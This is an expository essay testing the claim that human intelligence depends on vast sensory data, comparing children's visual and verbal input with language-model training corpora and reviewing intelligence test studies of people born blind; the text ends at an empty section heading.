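# Does human intelligence depend on how much sensory data a person receives? Evidence from blindness, deafness, limb absence and twins

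## The sensory-data argument and how it can be tested

The sensory-data argument is the claim that human intelligence depends on a very large amount of sensory input, so people are not especially efficient learners. AI researchers developed it in disputes over how people compare with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. A child learns to talk, argue and play board games from a tiny fraction of that much language, and many observers conclude that the human brain is by far the better learner. Defenders of the sensory-data argument reply that this comparison leaves out most of what a child takes in through the eyes, ears and skin.

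One way to test the argument is to study people who receive much less through their senses. These include people born blind, deaf or, rarely, both, and people who grow up without limbs or unable to move. Psychologists have tested many of them. They have also compared twins, adopted children and children who missed school, which bears on the related question of how much surroundings of any kind account for differences in intelligence between people.

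### The argument in steps

1. Developers train language models on trillions of words, while a child hears some tens of millions by the age of five.
2. The child also sees, hears, touches, smells and tastes for as long as it is awake.
3. Counted in bytes, this sensory stream is as large as the model's text, or larger.
4. So the child needed about as much data as the model did, and is not the better learner.

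Few people dispute the argument's first step, that people learn from far fewer words than language models do. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five, and that children in homes with little talk hear perhaps a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads a good deal may have reached 400 million. The language models of the time had learned from between 500 billion and several trillion tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. That is up to 100,000 times as much language as a child receives, and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adults receive. Frank adds that even the children who hear the least can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

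The gap has grown since. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for the leading models. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference. The low end of his range gives a difference of about 50,000-fold, which is still large enough to support the point.

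Defenders of the argument concentrate on the byte count in step 3. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, March 2024). He estimated that a child takes in about 10^15 bytes of visual data by the age of four, while a language model is trained on 2 × 10^13 bytes of text.

Getting from there to step 4 requires the premise, usually unstated, that a byte of sight is worth about as much to a learner as a byte of text. In the same conversation, Lex Fridman raised the objection that language is already compressed, so a sentence may hold more usable knowledge than the same number of bytes of video. LeCun answered that the physical world is much richer than anything language can express. The essayist Gwern Branwen takes the objection further in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*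 (2024), calling the raw sensory bitrate "meaningless" because nearly all of the input is predictable. He gives the example of a person sitting in a room and staring at a computer screen. He also notes that attempts to measure the content of an image usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

James Betker, a machine-learning engineer, anticipated this objection in *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (July 2023). He replied that text from the internet is highly redundant too, since people write about the same politics, sport and food day after day, and that repetition helps a learner find out what matters. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that sensory data and text are equally redundant. Consecutive seconds of looking at a wall differ far less than consecutive sentences do.

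### Why efficiency bears on intelligence itself

One might grant all of this and still ask why it matters how much data people needed, so long as they end up clever. The reason is that an influential definition makes efficiency the essence of intelligence. Chollet (2019) proposed to measure the intelligence of a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from one to the other. Priors are whatever the learner brings to the data, such as built-in structure and earlier learning. In schematic form, averaged over the tasks:

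```
intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)
```

Chollet divides by priors and experience because skill alone can mislead. A developer with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in answers, can give a system any level of skill even if it cannot cope with anything new. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning tests Chollet designed, still uses his definition and takes artificial general intelligence to be a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. One of the two speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

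Under this definition, the sensory-data argument greatly affects how a child's intelligence compares with a language model's. Suppose the two reach the same skill at the same tasks with similar priors. The child is vastly more intelligent if it needed a hundred-thousandth of the model's data, but only equally intelligent if it needed the same amount.

Counting bytes also overstates experience as Chollet defines it, because his definition includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. A thousand hours of looking at the same nursery ceiling add almost nothing to the denominator, and neither does the thousandth copy of a news story. Excluding this repetition therefore lowers the model's total as well as the child's.

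A separate difficulty is that children may need little data partly because evolution has already done much of the learning. Frank lists this among his candidate explanations of the gap, along with rich sensory experience and the fact that adults talk *with* children and simplify what they say. Patel thinks the genome is too small to hold that much learning. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading language model (the numbers that training adjusts) fill terabytes. He concludes that evolution more likely shaped how the brain learns than what it knows. His argument limits how much ready-made knowledge genes can store, but it leaves open how much a good learning rule, or a few well-placed biases, can reduce the experience a child needs.

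### Who holds which view

Betker and LeCun start from similar arithmetic but use it for opposite purposes. Betker was answering people who marvel at a three-year-old and infer that language models must be missing something important. He compared the child with Llama 65B, which Meta had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and judged that the child had very likely taken in at least as much data. His figures are rough, as he acknowledges by calling them napkin math. He uses them to defend current models, arguing that if the child had as much data, its cleverness is not evidence of a flaw in how the models learn.

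LeCun uses the size of the visual stream to argue that text is not enough. He told Fridman that most of what people know comes from observing the world and interacting with it, and that a system that only predicts words will not acquire this knowledge. He has since left Meta and founded AMI, a company that aims to build systems that learn from video. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at roughly the same size. He kept his conclusion even though the earlier fifty-fold advantage was gone, which suggests that he cares more about the kind of data than the amount.

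LeCun may not accept step 4. In the conversation with Fridman, he says that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and asks what learning or reasoning architecture machines lack. That is close to the view the sensory-data argument opposes. Patel uses the same 20 hours as evidence for human efficiency, and adds that self-driving systems have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more experience even if one counts the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes infants of about eight months who repeatedly throw toys off a high chair to see them fall. Those infants are running experiments, and they can learn more from an experiment than its amount of sensory data would suggest.

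Patel and Gwern both answer the argument by pointing to disabled people. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel writes that blind and deaf people may lack skills that depend on the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes humans smart. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than his figure of 200 million tokens. He gives no count to support this, and the claim is doubtful in general because a child of signing parents receives language all day.

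Gwern's version is more guarded. He writes that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but that their fluid intelligence often stays normal, which he says could not happen if sensory bandwidth were so critical. Neither writer cites a study for these statements, and the two don't quite agree. Explaining where they differ requires some terms from intelligence testing.

### What an intelligence test measures

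An intelligence test is a set of short tasks, such as defining words, repeating digits backwards, completing a pattern of shapes, and arranging blocks to match a picture. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor lies behind these correlations. Psychologists call this factor general intelligence, or *g*. It is a statistical summary of how people differ, and does not by itself show that the brain contains a single faculty of intelligence.

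Raymond Cattell later divided general ability in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, such as the pattern of shapes, with little help from acquired knowledge. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge and verbal skill, which a vocabulary test measures. The two go together in most people, but a person can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, a clever child who arrives in a new country may solve the patterns easily but fail a vocabulary test in the local language. Gwern describes a difference of this kind when he says that deaf and blind people do worse at language but keep their fluid intelligence, while Patel's "same general intelligence" doesn't allow for one.

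Test makers scale IQ scores so that a large sample of the population has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130. An IQ score only ranks a person among other people of the same age, so it doesn't measure how much more a human can do than a machine or an animal.

When Patel calls deaf people "fully general intelligences", he seems to mean that they can learn any trade, follow an argument and cope with new situations. A person with an IQ of 85 can do all that too. If a group of blind people averaged 90, his main point would still hold, but the 10-point gap would be a real effect that needs explaining. LeCun would object to the word "general", because he told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised, shaped by what was useful for survival. Psychologists can accept that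 and still use *g*, which concerns differences within one species.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The debate tends to mix up the claims that intelligence requires sensory data, that it depends on how much a person receives, and that differences in sensory data explain differences in intelligence between people. The evidence for each claim comes from a different group of people.

**The necessity claim** is that intelligence cannot develop without some particular sense, or without a body that can act on things. One group of people who lack the sense but reason normally is enough to refute it. LeCun says that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which might even be simulated. He does not claim that this requires sight, and a blind child has touch and sound. But he stresses interaction, so people who have never been able to grasp or move an object are an important test of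 his view. Gwern doubts that AI models are held back by lacking a body, because training them on robot data has so far not improved their other abilities.

**The quantity claim** is that the total amount of sensory data a person receives sets their level of intelligence. Steps 3 and 4 depend on it. On Betker's figures, sight supplies more than 99 per cent of the bits and hearing a tiny fraction of 1 per cent. If the claim is true, blindness should greatly reduce intelligence and deafness should barely affect it. Someone who thinks language matters more than bandwidth would expect nearly the reverse, with the greatest risk to deaf children who grow up without full access to speech or sign.

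A defender of the argument could reply that intelligence stops rising once the data passes some threshold, and that a blind child might still pass it. Betker estimates that touch alone brings in about 4 million bits a second, more than eight times the rate a child would need to receive as much data by age three as Llama 65B was trained on. But the explanation would then no longer depend on visual data, which makes the totals so large.

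Chollet's fraction supports the same conclusion. If a blind adult has the same skill as a sighted one after a hundredth of the experience, then by this formula the blind adult would be about a hundred times more intelligent, which is implausible. A more sensible conclusion is that most of the sighted adult's visual data was not relevant experience.

**The differences claim** is that differences in environment explain why some people score higher than others. It can be false even if the necessity claim is true. Nearly all sighted children have spent about 16,000 hours awake in the light by age four, so visual experience explains little of the difference in their scores, even if none of them could have learned to reason without it. High heritability, meaning that much of the variation within a population is associated with genetic differences, therefore cannot show that sensory experience is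 dispensable.

| Case | Claim it tests | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Blind from birth | Necessity of sight; quantity | A large deficit on every kind of test |
| Deaf from birth | Necessity of hearing; quantity | Necessity: a large deficit. Quantity: almost none |
| Deaf and blind from early life | Necessity of sight or hearing; quantity | A severe deficit, even with good teaching |
| Without limbs, or unable to move | Necessity of acting on the world | Weak reasoning, most of all about objects and space |
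| Twins and adopted children | Differences | Children raised together are alike, whatever their genes |
| Deprivation and schooling | Differences | Scores fall with deprivation and rise with schooling |
| Machines with a child's data | Quantity | The machine gains the child's abilities |

Studies of deprived children can also test the argument. A child lying in a bare institution still receives light in both eyes all day, so the raw byte count barely changes, but the child has little novelty, conversation or chance to explore. If such children do badly, raw bytes are a poor measure of what they lost.

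Most of the human cases are natural experiments, in which the groups differ in a condition that no researcher assigned. A low average among blind children could have causes other than missing light, because premature birth and some infections can damage the brain as well as the eyes. A normal average is harder to attribute to other causes, provided that the testers did not exclude children with further disabilities. The tests also often differ between groups. Many tests of fluid reasoning consist of pictures, so examiners have often given blind people mainly verbal tests, whereas deaf people have often taken mainly non-verbal ones. A score of 100 may therefore not measure the same ability in both groups.

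## How much data a child's senses deliver

Step 3 of the sensory-data argument comes from a short multiplication, which LeCun (2024) set out on a slide for a lecture at Harvard. A child's two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second, and by the age of four the child has spent 16,000 hours awake, or 11 hours a day:

```
2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes/s × 57,600,000 s ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes
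```

This is 1,150 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). LeCun put a language model's training text at 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes, so by his estimate the child receives 57 times as much data.

LeCun (2026) later lowered the rate to about 1 byte a second per fibre, which reduces the child's total to 115 terabytes, and raised the amount of text to 3 × 10^13 tokens of 3 bytes each, or 90 terabytes. The child's total fell from 57 times the text total to about 1.3 times. The tenfold cut in the fibre rate contributed more to this change than the larger text corpus did. The new rate is much closer to what physiologists have measured.

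### What one nerve fibre carries

Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded cells firing in guinea-pig retinas while showing the retinas short films of natural scenes. The films imitated the kinds of motion an eye meets, such as jumps of gaze and moving objects. The researchers repeated each film 60 to 100 times to separate signal from noise. A firing pattern that a cell repeats at the same moment of each showing carries information about the film, while variation between showings is noise. Subtracting the noise from the total variety of firing patterns gives the cell's information rate in bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 8 bits make a byte.

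The cells averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on their type. A guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres, and adding up the cell types gave 875,000 bits a second, or just under 9 bits per fibre. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, so at the same rate it would send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. LeCun's first figure of 10 bytes is 80 bits, about nine times what Koch and colleagues measured. His second figure of 1 byte, or 8 bits, is close to their result.

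Retinas may behave differently in a dish than in a living animal, but recordings from awake mice gave a similar figure. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that the cells fired much more often in awake animals, but each nerve impulse carried less information. The median was 7.5 bits a second. Other results vary more. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, and only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to simple flashes. Ten bits a second is a reasonable round number, though none of these recordings came from a human eye.

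LeCun's original figure of 80 bits a second per fibre makes more sense as a fibre's maximum capacity. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that a nerve impulse conveys about 2 bits and that strong stimulation can drive the fibres at 50 impulses a second, which gives a maximum of 100 bits a second per fibre. Koch and colleagues measured how much the nerve carries when the eye looks at ordinary scenes.

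### The calculation with measured rates

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong repeats LeCun's calculation for a 12-year-old, using the rate from Koch and colleagues. Its author multiplies one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2, because the two eyes see largely the same scene:

```
vision: 1,000,000 fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × 200,000,000 s
        = 2.4 × 10^15 bits (300 terabytes)

text:   4 × 10^13 tokens × 4 bits
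        = 1.6 × 10^14 bits (20 terabytes)
```

On these figures, the child has received about 15 times as much information as one of the largest open text corpora of 2026 contains. The text figure assumes that a token has four characters and that each character carries about 1 bit once redundancy is removed. Stored without compression at 16 bits a token, the same text takes up 80 terabytes, and the child has received only about four times as much. A four-year-old, with LeCun's 16,000 waking hours, would have received 86 terabytes, about the same as the uncompressed text.

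The 15-fold figure is biased in the child's favour because it relies on text compressed much more thoroughly than the vision. The estimate for text, one bit per character, leaves out whatever a good reader could guess from the context. Koch and colleagues analysed each cell separately, in stretches of up to 40 milliseconds. They note that cells partly duplicate each other's signals, but their total doesn't correct for this. It also counts a familiar room as new information every time the child sees it. The essay's author acknowledges that the estimate doesn't account for this longer-term repetition. If a childhood of vision could be compressed as thoroughly as the text, the child's lead would shrink and might disappear.

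The comparison also leaves out some of the model's data. Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, points out in a comment on the essay that leading models train on images as well as text. If the comparison counts what a sighted child sees, it should count those images too.

### Is sight more redundant than text?

Betker answered the redundancy objection by saying that internet text repeats itself too. Measurements suggest that sight is much more redundant than text. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each letter of English would carry 4.7 bits, but *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the real figure at about 1.3, so removing the predictable part shrinks text to a little over a quarter of its length. In the eye, Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, at 1.6 billion bits a second. Koch and colleagues'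 figure for the optic nerve is about 10 million bits a second, so the signal shrinks about 160-fold before it leaves the eye.

The visual signal may shrink further on the way to the brain's visual areas. *The restless brain* puts the flow at 10^10 bits a second reaching the retina, 10^6 leaving it and only 10^4 arriving at the layer of visual cortex that receives the signal. Its figure for the flow leaving the retina is a tenth of the estimate from Koch and colleagues, so these numbers are rough. If the figure for the cortex is close to right, a 12-year-old's visual cortex has received about a quarter of a terabyte, roughly an eightieth of the compressed text corpus.

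These comparisons don't fully answer Betker, because he was talking about repeated subject matter, which letter statistics don't measure. His own estimate of vision was too high. He multiplied 576 megapixels by 23 bits of colour and by two eyes to get 26 billion bits a second, about 2,000 times the output of the two optic nerves in the LessWrong calculation. But his argument about Llama 65B needed only 474,000 bits a second over the first three years, and the nerves deliver 25 times that. The same calculation for 80 terabytes of text would require 13.5 million bits a second, slightly more than the 12 million the nerves deliver.

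In a passage reproduced in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun explains why his team failed to train good systems by having them predict video pixel by pixel. When a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet or the pattern on the couch. In information theory, unpredictable detail counts as information, so compression cannot remove the many bits that the carpet contributes, even though few of them help a child learn anything. LeCun's current approach discards such detail and predicts only an abstract description of the scene. That makes sense for building machines, but it also means that his byte count includes a lot of data that he thinks a good learner should ignore.

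### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister count only the information that people can use to choose between actions, and arrive at about 10 bits a second. Their simplest example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. Each character of English carries about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. They disregard how hard the typist hits each key, because this doesn't affect the text.

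Tasks without typing give similar results. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or 12 a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's other examples, including reading, speech and the video game StarCraft, range from about 5 to 50. They compare these rates with a sensory input of roughly a billion bits a second, about 100 million times the output. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second without sleeping for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

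Ten bits a second over 12 years of waking life comes to 250 megabytes. The compressed text corpus holds 20 terabytes, 80,000 times as much, so the argument would fail at step 3 if this were the right measure of a child's training data.

The 10-bit figure probably isn't the right measure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, and so misses a great deal of complexity that the body and lower-level neural control can handle. A child might also learn from scenes it never acts on or remembers.

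Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised to suit. If it had adapted perfectly, the kittens would have learned log2(180/40), or about 2 bits, because they saw edges within a 40-degree range of angles instead of the normal 180. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes are just as compact, since they are much the same everywhere in the visual field and the brain needn't learn them separately for each point.

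The calculation measures how much the kittens learned, whereas the sensory-data argument is about how much data a learner needs. The kittens gained those 2 bits from early lives spent among stripes. Learning the usual angles of edges is also much simpler than learning to recognise a dog or to predict where a dropped cup will land. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning might bypass the limit, though they know of no convincing account of how. So 10 bits a second may greatly underestimate the data a child learns from, and the optic nerve's 12 million bits a second, about a million times higher, surely overestimates it.

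### How little of it is language

Frank estimates that a person has heard between 30 million and 200 million words by the age of 20, and reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million a year. The LessWrong essay cites a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, which found that adults speak a few million words a year around children under four, a rate within Frank's range. The essay also mentions BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, whose organisers use a round figure of 100 million words by the age of 13.

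Stored as plain text, 100 million words take up about 0.6 gigabytes. The eyes deliver that much data in under seven minutes at 12 million bits a second. Measuring childhood in bytes therefore gives all the words a child hears about the same weight as a few minutes of sight.

### What remains without sight or hearing

Blindness is a strong test of the quantity claim only if most sensory data comes through the eyes, and estimates of that share differ widely. Byrnes writes that sight supplies more than 99 per cent of the data, and sight and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. He says he recalled these figures from memory without checking them, and that people disagree about how to do the calculation. The LessWrong essay includes a guess that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position "might add another ~2×". If that means doubling the total, sight supplies half. LeCun told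 Fridman that touch has "a similar bandwidth" to vision and hearing a little less, which would mean sight supplies little more than a third.

None of these three figures comes with a measurement of touch or body position, but Betker does show how he calculated his. He counts 4 million touch receptors, each on or off once a second, and gets 4 million bits a second. For hearing, he multiplies 20,000 pressure readings a second by 8 bits to get 160,000 bits a second. Two papers on other subjects give figures in passing that make sight look dominant. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts vision at 280 million bits a second and hearing at 30,000. *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) puts all the senses together at about 10 million bits a second, which a single human eye would send at Koch and colleagues' rate.

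The disagreement is partly about where along the path to the brain to measure the data. Betker measures touch at the receptors in the skin. The comparable figure for sight is what the cones can transmit, which is over 3 billion bits a second for two eyes, or more than 99.8 per cent of the total. Only about 12 million bits a second leave the eyes. If all 4 million bits a second from touch reached the brain, sight would supply about three quarters of the total.

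Byrnes suggests that anyone comparing people with language models should include blind and deafblind people in the same table. The table below does this for 12-year-olds, with data in terabytes. Every row except the last uses 300 terabytes for sight. Some values are assumptions because the sources are vague. The half of the data that the LessWrong essay doesn't attribute to sight is divided equally among the other four senses, and LeCun's "a little less" for hearing is taken to mean 80 per cent of sight.

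| Assumption | Sees and hears | Blind | Deaf | Deafblind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: sight 99%, hearing 0.5% | 303 | 3 | 302 | 1.5 |
| Koch and colleagues for sight, Betker for the rest | 404 | 104 | 400 | 100 |
| LessWrong essay: sight 50% | 600 | 300 | 525 | 225 |
| LeCun: touch equal to sight | 840 | 540 | 600 | 300 |
| Betker for every sense | 660,000 | 104 | 660,000 | 100 |

If Byrnes remembers correctly, a child blind from birth would have received 3 terabytes of sensory data by age 12, less than a twentieth of the 80 terabytes of plainly stored text. If that child reasons as well as a sighted one, people do not need as much data as language models do.

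If sight supplies half of the data or less, normal intelligence in blind people is much weaker evidence of how much data a person needs. A blind child would still receive several times as much data as the text corpus contains, and a defender could argue that losing half of a very large amount makes little difference.

By Betker's figures, a blind child loses more than 99.9 per cent of its sensory input but still receives more data than the language model. The prediction therefore depends on whether intelligence stops rising once input passes some threshold.

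Deaf children keep at least 70 per cent of the data in every row, so the prediction for them hardly depends on these assumptions, and a large deficit would need some explanation other than the number of bytes. Deafblind children lose the most in every row, but how much they lose depends heavily on the estimate for touch. They might receive 1.5 terabytes or, if LeCun is right about touch, 300 terabytes, as much as the eyes alone deliver to a sighted child.

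## Intelligence test scores of people born blind

Children born blind usually remember spoken numbers and letters better than sighted children do, although the quantity claim implies that they should do badly on every kind of intelligence test. Their verbal knowledge is normal or moderately below normal. Their results on reasoning are mixed and the hardest to interpret.

### How psychologists test without pictures

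Psychologists usually give blind people only the verbal half of an ordinary intelligence test. The best-known tests, the Wechsler scales for adults (WAIS) and children (WISC), traditionally had a verbal half and a performance half. Examiners leave out the performance half because it consists of pictures, puzzles and patterned blocks. In the verbal half, the examiner reads the questions aloud. The person defines words, explains what two things have in common or what to do in an everyday situation, answers general-knowledge questions, does mental arithmetic and repeats strings of digits. The fourth edition of the children's test, the WISC-IV, groups these tasks into a verbal comprehension index and a working memory index.

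The two indices measure crystallised intelligence and working memory, but very little fluid reasoning. Finding what two things have in common takes some reasoning, but it is easier for a child who knows the words well.

The verbal questions also depend partly on sight. In *Are IQ tests enough to measure intelligence in the blind?*, Rączy and Korczyk (2018) note that nobody has standardised the Wechsler verbal scales on blind people, so a blind child's score only shows how the child ranks among sighted children. In *The psychometric properties of the WISC-IV verbal comprehension and working memory indices*, Salih, Khalil and Bakhiet (2025) adapted the questions for 166 visually impaired pupils in Khartoum. They changed 46 of the 198 questions, turning nine of them into objects a child could feel. They left the digit and letter tasks alone but altered 8 of the 21 questions about everyday situations.

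Their adapted test was reliable, meaning that its questions gave consistent results. Morash and McKerracher (2017), in *Low Reliability of Sighted-Normed Verbal Assessment Scores When Administered to Children*, reported that ordinary verbal tests with norms from sighted children had low reliability.

Picture tests work badly even for children with some sight. Gabrialavi (2010), in *Intellectual Abilities of Blind and Partially Sighted Children*, gave them to 28 partially sighted Lithuanian children whose average verbal IQ was 94.5. On a speeded task with small symbols, they scored 1.8 standard deviations below the norm, equivalent to 27 IQ points. When copying block patterns, which have larger shapes and less fine detail, they scored only 0.4 standard deviations below. Poor eyesight probably explains much of the deficit on the first task.

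Blind children can instead be tested by touch. Dutch psychologists developed the Intelligence Test for Visually Impaired Children (ITVIC) for pupils aged 6 to 15 who read braille. Besides verbal tasks, it contains puzzles solved by hand, such as copying a pattern with blocks, finding the raised figure that doesn't belong with three others, and completing an analogy between shapes. In another task, the examiner moves one of several magnetic objects on a metal board, and the child works out its new position relative to the rest.

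According to Gabrialavi, the ITVIC's norms come from braille-educated children. An average score therefore means that a child is typical of blind children, but doesn't show how blind children compare with sighted ones. To compare them, researchers need a touch test that both groups can take. The obvious candidate is a tactile matrix puzzle, in which the person feels a grid of shapes and chooses the piece that completes it. Rączy and Korczyk list two such tests. One, from the 1960s, was made of balsa wood and sandpaper, and its makers discontinued it because it cost too much. A later one used three-dimensional objects.

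Few psychologists have such tests at hand. According to *collaborative assessment*, a handout from the American Printing House for the Blind, no intelligence test on the market was designed specifically for children with impaired vision.

### Verbal and memory scores in children

Warren's *Blindness and Children* describes two early comparisons on the Wechsler verbal tasks. In 1969, Tillman and Osborne compared blind and sighted children aged 7 to 11 and found that the blind children did better at repeating digits, while the sighted children did better at saying what two things have in common. Smits and Mommers found the same strength in digit memory among blind Dutch children in 1976. Tillman and Osborne had chosen groups with equal overall scores, so their study cannot show whether blindness lowers or raises the overall score.

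Gabrialavi's study is better evidence about the overall level, because she tested 42 blind children, about four fifths of all the braille-educated children in Lithuania. Their average verbal IQ was 95.8, compared with a norm of 100. With a group of that size, the true average could plausibly be between about 91 and 100. The children scored 0.83 standard deviations above the norm on digit memory and close to the norm on vocabulary. They did worst at explaining everyday situations, scoring 0.67 standard deviations below the norm. Gabrialavi suspects that these questions measure limits on a blind child's experience more than limits on thinking, since some of them concern visual matters.

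Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis (2020) made the largest comparison that includes sighted children, in *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?*. They tested 249 children aged 6 to 16 in South Africa and Austria with the verbal comprehension and working memory parts of the WISC-IV. The blind and visually impaired children attended special schools, and none had multiple disabilities. The table gives the average scores, with the number of children in brackets.

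| Country and index | Blind | Visually impaired | Sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, working memory | 120.5 (45) | 110.4 (58) | 103.2 (52) |
| South Africa, verbal comprehension | 80.2 (45) | 78.5 (58) | 92.1 (52) |
| Austria, working memory | 114.0 (19) | 102.6 (31) | 106.8 (44) |
| Austria, verbal comprehension | 89.6 (19) | 90.3 (31) | 99.5 (44) |

In South Africa, the blind children led by 17 points on working memory and trailed by 12 on verbal comprehension. In Austria, they led by 7 and trailed by 10. The Austrian lead in working memory is uncertain because it comes from only 19 blind children, whose scores varied widely. The verbal deficit was similar in both countries and remained after Rindermann and colleagues adjusted for social status and, in South Africa, for ethnicity.

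The scores are only comparable within each country. The researchers tested the South African children in English, although 129 of the 155 spoke Afrikaans or Xhosa as their first language, and scored them against German norms. Their low verbal scores therefore partly reflect the language of the test. With the two countries combined, blind children scored 118.6 on working memory and sighted children scored 104.8. On verbal comprehension, blind children scored 83.0 and sighted children scored 95.5. This verbal gap is larger than the gap in either country because South Africans made up a larger share of the blind children than of the sighted children.

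Rindermann and colleagues also average the two indices and get almost the same result for blind children (100.8) as for sighted children (100.2). But the average includes no test of fluid reasoning, and the groups score about the same only because the blind children's better memory offsets their weaker verbal knowledge. With different weights, either group could score higher. The average is therefore weak evidence for Patel's claim that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

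### Better memory, but mainly for words

Studies of adults confirm the memory advantage and show that it is fairly specific to verbal memory. Arcos, Harhen and colleagues (2022), in *Superior verbal but not nonverbal memory in congenital blindness*, compared 20 adults born blind with 22 blindfolded sighted adults of similar age and education. The blind adults recalled more letters, forwards and backwards. They also recalled more when they had to judge whether a sum such as "5 × 3 + 8 = 23" was correct after every letter, which makes it hard to repeat the letters silently. They judged the sums more accurately too.

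The researchers then played two sequences, of either letters or meaningless sounds, and asked whether they were identical. The blind group did better with letters at every length. With sounds, it did better at only one length, and the overall difference was not significant.

In *Enhanced verbal abilities in the congenitally blind*, Occelli, Lacey and colleagues (2017) found a similar split between people born blind and sighted people of similar age and education. The blind group did better on every verbal task, but the groups did not differ significantly on the spatial tasks. In one spatial task, according to Arcos and colleagues, participants felt a grid of cubes and remembered where the targets were.

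One explanation is practice. A blind pupil cannot glance back at a page or a blackboard, so has to remember more. Arcos and colleagues point out that simultaneous interpreters and musicians, who also practise, have unusually good verbal memories. Another possibility is that the brain's visual areas, which receive no input from the eyes, are used for verbal tasks instead. Blind people whose visual cortex responds more strongly during verbal tasks tend to remember words better, though this correlation doesn't prove that using the visual cortex improves their memory.

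Better working memory in blind people is poor evidence that they have better fluid intelligence. The two correlate at around 0.5 or higher in the general population, but Rindermann and colleagues cite reviews of many experiments in which memory training improved fluid intelligence or IQ by only 0.08 to 0.24 standard deviations. Rączy and Korczyk propose using a working memory task to estimate intelligence in blind people, since such a task doesn't need pictures. If blind people have had unusual practice in using their memory, this method would overestimate their other abilities.

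### Reasoning with words

The most direct study of reasoning is *Deductive Reasoning and Working Memory Skills in Individuals with Blindness* (Heled, Elul and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested 60 Hebrew-speaking adults in four groups of 15: people blind from birth, people who had lost their sight at about age 20 on average, sighted people wearing blindfolds, and sighted people without blindfolds.

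In one test, participants worked out the meaning of an invented word from up to five spoken clues, each more specific than the last. The four groups did about equally well. The other test came from a battery that Israeli vocational centres use to assess job applicants. Participants heard short arguments and chose the right conclusion from four options. For example, they had to work out how two women are related from each one's relationship to a third. On this test, the people born blind did worse than the sighted people without blindfolds, but about as well as the blindfolded ones.

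The comparison with the first of these sighted groups is unfair, because its members could also use pen and paper. Heled and colleagues attribute the difference to memory load rather than reasoning ability. In support, they report that working memory accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in deduction scores among blindfolded people and 45 per cent among those born blind, but had no significant effect among people who could take notes.

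If memory were the only obstacle, the people born blind should have beaten the blindfolded group at deduction, because they had the best working memory of all four groups, but they did not. Heled and colleagues suggest that working out relations between people or things also has a spatial component, which blind people tend to find harder. With groups this small, the result could also be due to chance.

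As a control test, Arcos and colleagues had their participants complete analogies such as "wrist is to shoulder as ankle is to ...". The blind adults, who read the items in braille, got 68 per cent right and the sighted adults 71 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups' vocabulary scores were also similar. These results don't fit Gwern's remark that blind people do much worse at language, although the verbal comprehension scores of the South African and Austrian children give it some support.

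### Reasoning by touch

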